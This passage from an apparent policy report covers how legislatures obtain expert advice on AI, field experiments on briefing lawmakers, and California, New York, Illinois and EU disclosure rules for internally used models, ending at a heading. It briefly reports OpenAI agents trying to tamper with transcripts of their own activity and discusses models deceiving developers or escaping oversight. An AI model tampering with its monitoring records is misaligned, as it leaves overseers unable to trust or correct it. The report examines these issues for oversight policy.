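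The group concluded that the state should start by finding out more. It recommended that developers publish information about their safety practices, that the law protect employees who report dangers, that outsiders be able to examine models, and that companies report serious incidents. It did not endorse any bill. Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing centre. In July he added safety disclosures and incident reports, drawing on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto and 104 days after the final report.

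Senators also gathered expert advice, at the Insight Forums of 2023, but Congress still has no comparable law. The main reason is probably who asked for the advice, rather than its quality. Newsom had requested the report himself, and he alone had stopped the earlier bill. Once the experts had told him which rules they thought the evidence supported, he could sign a bill based on those rules without reversing himself. In Washington, the senators sent their roadmap to committees whose leaders had not requested it and did not have to act on it.

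California also had a smaller political problem. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, most legislators had already voted for a stronger bill, and Wiener had a new bill ready to amend. The working group could concentrate on frontier models, while the senators' roadmap also covered jobs, elections, copyright and research funding. The group's recommendations put a relatively small burden on companies, since several labs were already publishing safety policies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

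The report may have mattered less than this sequence suggests. Wiener introduced SB 53 five months before the report was final, and he might have strengthened the bill anyway. New York also passed an AI safety law, apparently without a comparable expert commission, though Bores has a degree in computer science and could supply some of the expertise. The working group most likely influenced what SB 53 contained and Newsom's willingness to sign it. Supporters of SB 1047 could add that the state waited a year for a weaker law. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and it omits SB 1047's requirement for a way to shut models down.

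The worries about independence applied to this advice too. Li runs an AI company, World Labs. Legislators in Sacramento and Washington are also drawing on the same small group of people. Li, Cuéllar and Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, all spoke at Stanford's boot camp for congressional aides in 2026.

### Advice in other parliaments

Some parliaments still have a technology assessment office like the one Congress gave up. Germany's parliament has had its Office of Technology Assessment since 1990. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, and a group with a member from each party in parliament helps choose the topics. Transformer reports that the office published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, a third of the time OTA's reports could take. So an office of this kind can keep up with AI reasonably well, at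 least when the subject is a product anyone can try. Studying what happens inside American labs would be much harder. Germany's main AI rules also come from the European Union, so a good report to the German parliament does not lead directly to a German law.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works on a smaller scale. Members of both houses and outside experts sit on its board. It is best known for briefings of about four pages, which outside specialists review before publication. Doctoral students write many of them during placements of about three months. Research funders usually pay for these placements, so Parliament relies partly on outside money for its advice. The briefings are short enough for a busy member to read and quick to update, but too short to settle a dispute such as how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic.

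Brazil's Senate lets citizens suggest questions for each committee hearing. Staff pass the most relevant ones to the chair, and AI tools now help sort them. In 2024 people sent in 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, about 157 per hearing, according to Noveck. Staff also write to people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, which she says triples or quadruples participation and brings in much more relevant questions.

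Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself and can pay more than normal civil service salaries. But the institute is part of the government, and Parliament depends on what it publishes or agrees to share. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. In December the magazine Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had since indicated that international principles should come first. A committee can expect a written reply to its recommendations, but it cannot make ministers introduce a bill, because the government controls most of the time for legislation in the House of Commons.

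## Field experiments on whether expert information moves legislators

It is usually hard to tell from ordinary records whether expert advice changed a legislator's decisions, because the members who ask for a briefing on a bill are often the ones who already favor the bill. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive the information. If the legislators who receive it then behave differently from those who don't, by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

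Researchers also have to choose what to measure. A legislator can open an email without agreeing to a meeting, sit through a meeting without changing their mind, and change their mind without sponsoring a bill. Whether a bill passes is the hardest outcome to study, because each bill gives researchers only one result, even if they contacted a hundred legislators.

### Opening an email

The experiment closest to automated AI research took place in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group got only background on the think tank. Each kind of email had one version about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.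 One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar that December, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones with legislators of both parties.

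These are relative increases, so they are hard to interpret without a baseline response rate. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, expert information would have raised the number to 12.8 and a story to 13.4, a difference of less than one office. If only 2 in 100 had responded, the figures would be 2.6 and 2.7.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information. But the experiment measured clicks and attendance, which do not show that anyone was persuaded. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so the other emails may have done better partly because they offered something more interesting to click on.

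Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Congress is well staffed compared with state legislatures, but by 2026 its members were no longer new to AI.

Whose story an email tells also seems to matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each of 5,946 to 11,212 emails to federal and state lawmakers who already worked on substance use. Recipients clicked more when the sender told their own story. Telling someone else's story did not help and sometimes reduced clicks. Jacob Coxon told his own story about leaving Anthropic, though most members probably learned of it from the news or from colleagues.

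However, attention to a message doesn't show that a legislator agrees with it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, so an advocate who judged a story by its clicks could be reducing support. Replies don't show agreement either, because an office can answer a letter without forming a view on what it says. In an experiment described in The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, state legislators answered letters written by AI and by people at rates that differed by less than 2%.

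### Getting a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donating to campaigns helps people get a meeting. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members who would attend had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only a random selection of the offices this. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told.

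The experiment measured who came to the meeting, not what they did afterwards, but its results suggest that independent researchers are at a disadvantage. If an academic who studies automated AI research meets a junior aide and a donor meets the chief of staff, the academic's advice has to pass through more people to reach the legislator, even if it is better than the donor's.

### Changing beliefs and local policy

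*How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports two experiments in Brazil that separately test whether research changes what politicians believe and what they do. The experiments involved 2,150 municipalities, reached through a national confederation. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, but on average did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries.

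In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

That is a large effect for a piece of information, but a mayor can simply have the letters sent. A member of Congress who becomes convinced that labs should report on automated research needs a majority in both chambers and probably the president's signature. The information was also welcome to mayors, because the letters could raise more revenue with little effort. Briscese and List have planned a survey experiment in which US state policymakers receive less welcome evidence, that a policy had no effect.

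### Sponsoring a bill

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested in-person briefings while working as an intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature. The study covered 76 members and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer briefed each member on four randomly chosen bills, covering the problem, the cost and the changes to the law. The main outcome was whether the member cosponsored the bill, meaning they publicly added their name to it.

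Members cosponsored 8.1% of the bills on which they had no briefing and 13.5% of those on which they had one, a gain of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). This is a relative increase of two thirds, but if 100 legislators were all briefed on a typical bill, 86 or 87 of them still would not cosponsor it. Each additional cosponsor would take about 19 briefings.

Most of the gain came from members who were already inclined to agree with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer estimated this inclination from how often each member had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of agreement, briefings roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%. Briefings made little difference among members who rarely agreed with the sponsor.

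One bill contained a serious drafting error, and members who learned about the error from the briefings were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had already corrected it. Zelizer singled out this one bill afterwards, so the result is much less certain than the main finding. It is still encouraging, because it suggests that legislators can use technical information to reject a proposal as well as to support one.

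Zelizer found that information spread beyond one-to-one briefings in two ways. When a member received a briefing on a bill, officemates also became more likely to cosponsor it, and the effect on them was nearly 80% as large as the effect on the briefed member. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with Zelizer, presents this as lawmakers taking cues from better-informed colleagues. In a separate experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new members randomly selected bills to discuss at its meetings. The selected bills gained cosponsors and votes, with the largest gains among members who were not in the sponsor's party.

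A change in the same legislature is relevant to the proposals for a select committee on AI. A reorganisation abolished the state's joint committee on veterans' affairs, which had members from both chambers. The median House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills before the change and 4.7% after it, with no similar drop for other bills. The committee was not abolished at random, so something else could explain the drop. But it is what one would expect if the committee had been giving members information they could not easily get elsewhere.

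### The same facts from a lobbyist

A year after the first briefings, an experiment in the same legislature tested whether the messenger mattered. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had two people deliver the same information about veterans' bills. One was a caucus staffer, and the other was a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues, knew many legislators and had once interned at the legislature. The staffer met 25 of the 29 legislators assigned to him, and the advocate met 22 of 24.

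Only the staffer had an effect. In the raw figures, he raised cosponsorship by more than 10 percentage points, but by chance he had briefed members disproportionately often on two especially popular bills. Correcting for this reduced the gain to about 4 points, close to Zelizer's earlier result.

In three further experiments in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed about 200 legislators each time about student aid or building grants, and the researchers counted how many tweeted their support. Emails with research attached drew no more support than those without. In the last experiment, the control group got no email, and no legislator in either group tweeted. Some offices thanked the lobbyist for "sharing your views" and took no position.

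Lobbying may still work despite these results. With only 24 legislators assigned to the advocate, the first experiment could have missed a small effect, and an email followed by a tweet is a poor imitation of what a well-paid lobbyist does. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while someone is drafting the bill. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking the legislators' aides to dinner, but not by lobbying the aides in the capitol building. The millions that AI companies spend on lobbying may therefore buy influence that experiments of this kind would not detect.

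### Casting a vote

Learning what constituents think can also change how legislators vote. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted.

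*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports a less hopeful field experiment, in which most state legislators showed no interest in learning what the public thought. Both findings can be right if legislators rarely look for such information but use it when it reaches them just before a vote. A member could learn from a district poll that voters are worried about automated AI research, but not whether a lab's staff still understand the work their AI systems do.

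### How far this carries over to automated AI research

Most of these experiments involved advice that few people disputed. Of the six veterans' bills that reached the House floor in Zelizer's first study, only one received any votes against it. Zelizer thinks briefings work by making legislators less uncertain, and an honest briefing on an intelligence explosion might not do that. The estimates of returns to research effort, for example, are consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion.

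A briefing on a particular bill would be much closer to what Zelizer tested. An aide could explain what the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI measure and whether labs could refuse to take part. Neither point depends on who is right about the speed of AI progress. But the aide would have to keep the briefing up to date. The legislators who turned against the flawed veterans' bill were reacting to an error its sponsor had already fixed, and facts about AI go out of date faster than most.

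Party loyalty is a bigger obstacle now than when the Schiffs sent their emails. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) found in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the states looked bipartisan, but cooperation narrowed as lobbying grew and party lines hardened. If briefings mainly persuade people who already tend to agree with a bill's sponsor, they could widen the gap between the parties. The caucus discussions had the opposite effect, which is a reason to prefer a bipartisan committee to separate briefings for each party.

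Supporting a bill on AI can also be politically riskier for a legislator than supporting one on veterans. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), political funds that want lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who favour tougher rules. A legislator could therefore believe everything in a briefing and still not sponsor the bill. Axios also reports that Democratic state lawmakers use a private group chat to share bill language and discuss industry pressure. The chat may spread information much as the shared offices did in Zelizer's study, but only within one party.

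In Washington, a company's lobbyist can visit a legislator's office the day after an independent expert does. The experiments seldom tested such direct competition. Camp and colleagues note that legislators hear from so many people that most of these contacts cannot have large effects.

Other differences could make expert information more effective in Congress. Members probably know less about automated AI research than state legislators knew about veterans, so they may have more to learn from a briefing. Many of the people who understand automated research work for companies that lobby, so the same facts might have more effect if a committee aide or a CRS analyst presented them. However, the evidence that the messenger matters comes mainly from one caucus in one state.

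Congress could test whether briefings influence its members by choosing at random which House offices get one first. A single bill would not be enough. If half of the 435 offices were briefed and the effect was 5.4 percentage points, as Zelizer found, the standard error (a measure of how much the result would vary by chance) would be about 3 points, and the experiment would miss the effect more often than not. Zelizer avoided this problem by including 16 bills at once, and Congress has introduced enough AI bills to do the same.

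## What the law requires companies to reveal about internal AI use

An aide can brief a legislator only on what people outside the labs have learned. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that force AI companies to reveal more. To see how much companies would have to reveal about automated AI research under these laws, suppose that in December 2026 a company with revenue well above $500 million a year lets AI take over most of its research, and nobody gets hurt. The company uses a new model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that it does not plan to release.

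The company would have to send California a confidential summary of any assessment it had made of the catastrophic risks, probably within three months. It would have to send similar summaries to Illinois, and probably New York, in 2027. It might also have to send documents to the European Commission, but it is unclear whether the EU's rules apply to a model used only inside the company. No federal AI law would require it to tell Congress or any agency. None of these laws would require it to disclose the most important fact, that AI was now doing most of the research.

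### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main requirements apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a transparency report on each new model, but only when they make it available to a third party, so the company in the example would not have to publish one.

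Two other duties do cover internal use. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

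This law comes closer than any other American law now in force to requiring a report on automated AI research, but a company could comply without mentioning the subject. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover very fast AI progress, so a company that believed the AI systems doing its research were under control could report this and leave out how much of the research they did. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies have much discretion over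 these reports and offers a common standard for writing them.

A summary could also arrive too late to be much use. In Chan and colleagues' worked example of an intelligence explosion, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, less than the time between two summaries.

The office must restrict the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The law lets the office and the attorney general send reports of safety incidents to the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this provision does not mention the summaries. California legislators therefore have no clear way to obtain the document most likely to discuss internal AI use.

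Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has already suffered harm. Legislators narrowed the definition this way while amending the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

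The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity. This may have met the definition, because OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and not their honesty. But OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company that hosts AI models did not make a catastrophe more likely.

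The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a template. They use the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and they require nearly the same quarterly summaries. They differ more in what officials can do with the information.

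New York gave the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to get the office's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule. DIGIT may pass the summaries, as well as incident reports, to "other governmental entities", which presumably include the legislature. It may also consider new reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps ask for figures on research automation without a new law.

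Large developers must also register with DIGIT before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. DIGIT can use the registrations to see which companies to watch, but the form covers owners and contacts, not models. The office will get some technical help from a new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and help review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

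The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that kept its new model on servers outside the state and let only its San Francisco staff use it might have no obligations to DIGIT.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to register from 2027, and to publish a framework and hire an auditor from 2028. It sets no separate start date for the quarterly summaries, so they presumably begin in 2027.

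The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for the report, but the company may redact their copy as well, so the auditor could know much more than the state. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, not how much of its research AI is doing. In the example, the first audit would come more than a year after the company automated its research.

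| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European Commission's AI Office |
| Regular report on internal use | Quarterly risk summary | Quarterly risk summary | Quarterly risk summary | None on a fixed schedule |
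| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials send the summaries to legislators? | No express provision | Apparently, at DIGIT's discretion | No express provision | Not applicable |

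The threshold is a weakness in all three state laws. Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases did not reach it, and if the model in the example had not either, its developer would not have to report on it to any of the three states. Better software also lets a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so very capable models could fall below the threshold in an intelligence explosion driven by software. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition.

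Bores, Gounardes and other sponsors of these laws write in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that they expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently act. They urge the labs to agree on a way of pacing development that outsiders can verify.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models that a company "places on the market" and systems that it "puts into service". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against applying either phrase to a model used only inside the company, and treats the question as open.

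Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think the Act covers most internal use. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's "own use". According to a recital, or explanatory passage, a model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that does AI research needs tools and access to code and chips, so its developer would almost certainly have to build it into a larger system.

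The company could reply that the Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is for work such as building a model to study safety, not for speeding up the development of a commercial product. Their reading seems better, though recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves. If the company used the model only in California, it could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

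If the Act does apply, it covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release the model.

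Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a general description of a company's safety procedures, because the code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. But if they are right about the recital, an internal model can count as on the market, and the company would seem to have to submit the detailed report as well. Nobody has settled whether internal models count, so the Commission could learn much more than California or nothing at all.

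### Three gaps and what later laws changed

Kwon and Casper examined the European and California rules, New York's Act and a federal bill that has not become law, and found three gaps that could let a model escape oversight if its developer never released it. They published in January 2026, when California's law was weeks old and New York's had not taken effect, so they could study what the rules require but not how companies behave under them.

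California and New York require companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A lab could go from testing a model to relying on it with no clear point at which its use became extensive. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it.

Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do far more, even though no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. The company decides which changes are large enough. Illinois also left that decision to the company, though an auditor could notice if the company ignored its own criteria.

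Users, researchers and journalists can examine a released model, but a regulator may not know that a company has an internal one. Kwon and Casper credit New York for requiring companies to register, and Illinois has since added the same requirement. They also found that neither state could independently check the quarterly summaries. From 2028, Illinois's auditors should be able to check whether a company sent its summaries and whether it made misleading statements about risk.

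Illinois has therefore narrowed the third gap and left the other two mostly open. Chan and colleagues also conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. One very useful indicator they cite is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published this figure voluntarily, and none of the three state laws specifically requires it.

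### Federal review and export controls

The federal government has no equivalent of these state laws. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before release. The government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the review is tied to release, a company that never released its model would have nothing to submit.

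Export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, give the government a much stronger tool. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a security concern it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports.

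The order also covered foreign nationals who worked in the United States, so the government could use export controls to stop some of a lab's own researchers from using a model. But export controls do not require a company to explain what a model is doing, and officials would have to know about an internal model before they could restrict access to it.

Congress has had trouble finding out how the administration makes these decisions. In early August, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials nine questions on matters such as legal authority, who decides, and how a company can appeal, and asked for a reply within 30 days (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information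 on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still withholding details.

### What Congress and the Federal Trade Commission can compel

A congressional committee could use a subpoena to get internal figures on research automation. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, but the Supreme Court has interpreted this requirement broadly since *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). Deciding whether to regulate automated AI research would surely qualify. A company cannot refuse just because the documents contain trade secrets, though committees often negotiate over who may read them.

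Enforcing a congressional subpoena can be slow. Either chamber can hold a company in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the alternative is usually a lawsuit. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified ads website. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena the following March. In August, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered Backpage's chief executive to comply.

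Subpoenas are also limited to existing documents and testimony. If a lab has never measured how much of its research AI does, a committee cannot use a subpoena to make it start. For now this is less of a problem at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already collect such figures. A committee could ask both companies for the data behind their published numbers, and ask Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment.

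The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

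These are consumer protection investigations, so they fit automated research only loosely, because an internal model has no customers to mislead. But a lab might deceive customers if it falsely told them that its staff reviewed all AI-written code. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to answer questions about their AI investments and partnerships. It could perhaps use the same power to ask companies how they use AI in research.

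A congressional committee could then ask the FTC for the answers. Federal law restricts what the FTC may publish, but it does not let the agency withhold confidential business information from Congress. A committee might get the facts sooner this way than by fighting a lab in court.

### Whistleblowers

Kwon and Casper consider employees an essential source of information, since regulators may not know what to ask for. California bars companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates.

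Few employees qualify for the law's whistleblower protections. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature dropped contractors from the bill. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have been covered. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not reports to state legislators or posts on X. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority". Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

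Illinois protects the same narrow group and also lets them report to its emergency agency. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, which Kwon and Casper criticise. But the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety, including to Congress or a state legislature. A researcher in a New York office may therefore have more protection than a colleague in San Francisco when talking to a legislator.

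Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, federal securities law has also barred it from retaliating against employees who tell a member of Congress about conduct they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud. This might protect an employee who reported that executives had misled investors about how far AI had taken over the research, but not one who simply thought Congress ought to know, because automating research is neither fraud nor a violation of any AI law.

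### Trade secrets and classified information

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping much of this information secret. A lab may have spent years and a lot of money on its training methods, and a regulator could expose them to rivals through a records request or a security breach. Kwon and Casper accept this concern, and add that models used to automate research may be more valuable than anything a lab has released, so foreign governments will want to steal them. Handling detailed reports safely would require secure buildings and expert staff, which a state emergency agency may not have.

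All three states let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the original for five years. Redaction is sensible for a training method but harder to justify for basic facts, such as how much of a lab's research AI does. A rival could learn something from that figure, but not how to reproduce the lab's work.

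Classification could also leave Congress with no independent expert to explain the government's technical evidence. The undisclosed concern behind June's order to Anthropic later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The five senators offered to accept the answers to their questions in a classified annex. Members of Congress can read such material, but they cannot discuss it in public or show it to an outside expert who lacks a clearance.

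Sharing reports between states would be easier. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York could probably share its quarterly summaries this way, but California might need to change its law first.

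## Proposals for reporting and inspection, and precedents in other industries

None of the laws in force in December 2026 requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request figures on work done without human review from companies that have agreed to let the government test their models. Tests of a model before its release would also have to measure its ability to do AI research.

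The government already has testing agreements to build on. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But participation would stay voluntary, and MeriTalk reports that Harrigan's office also ruled out new regulatory mandates for AI companies. The sponsors' summary doesn't include a schedule for the requests, a penalty for refusing one or a report to Congress.

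The research test would often come only after months of internal use. The requests for internal figures would partly make up for this delay, since they cover the company's work and not just one finished model.

A lot would depend on how hard CAISI pressed for information. (The bill predates the agency's renaming as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described concerns about the agency's independence, because its staff were reporting informally to an office of the White House. A White House that wanted to avoid alarming news could discourage awkward requests, and the bill's sponsors would have no easy way to find out.

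### Other federal bills

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an August 2026 report for IFP by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills that would require reports on models a company uses only internally. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a company would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The Commerce Department would then have to notify congressional leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. That would give Congress a direct route to the information. The summary of the monitoring bill includes no such route. The word "unprompted" weakens the reporting requirement, because labs automate research by telling models to do it. A company could therefore argue that its ordinary research agents never trigger a report.

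Moran's office announced this bill in June 2026, about two months before the monitoring bill. He had raised automated research at the China committee hearing a year earlier, so the wait for a bill touching the subject was closer to 12 months than 14.

The FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws. Companies would send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As in California, a company could comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

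The draft Great American AI Act combines transparency rules, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Tech Policy Press describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary pre-release reviews. The audits are the part most likely to matter for automated research, because an auditor who examines the whole company, and not only its released products, can see models that never go through release testing.

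### Standard reports

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Some would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Real figures from several labs could greatly improve the estimates of r, which are now based on little data. Other indicators would help detect an explosion already under way, such as AI's share of research contributions and the pace of efficiency gains. The rest concern human oversight: how a company decides to widen its internal use of a model, how it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Many of these overlap with the 14 metrics.

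The strictest rules would apply to companies whose AI systems lead in research ability or exceed a set level of it. Such a threshold would cover capable models that fall below the training-compute limits in the state laws, but it would first require a reliable way to measure research ability.

Fist and colleagues want much of the same information but disagree about whether companies should be required to disclose it. They want companies to voluntarily publish figures on the science of AI, what models can do in AI research, and their own automation, including how often people review each type of task and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They want Congress to require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

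They think the danger of leaks is manageable. They argue that most leading labs in the United States and China probably know the technical basics already, and that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. But they say some breakthroughs should stay secret or be disclosed only to the government.

If they are right about this, it is also a reason to make the reports compulsory. They say companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. They may be cautious because one of their criteria for policy is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. Mandatory confidential reports, with industry totals made public, would give legislators comparable figures without relying on each lab's goodwill.

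### Who would read the reports

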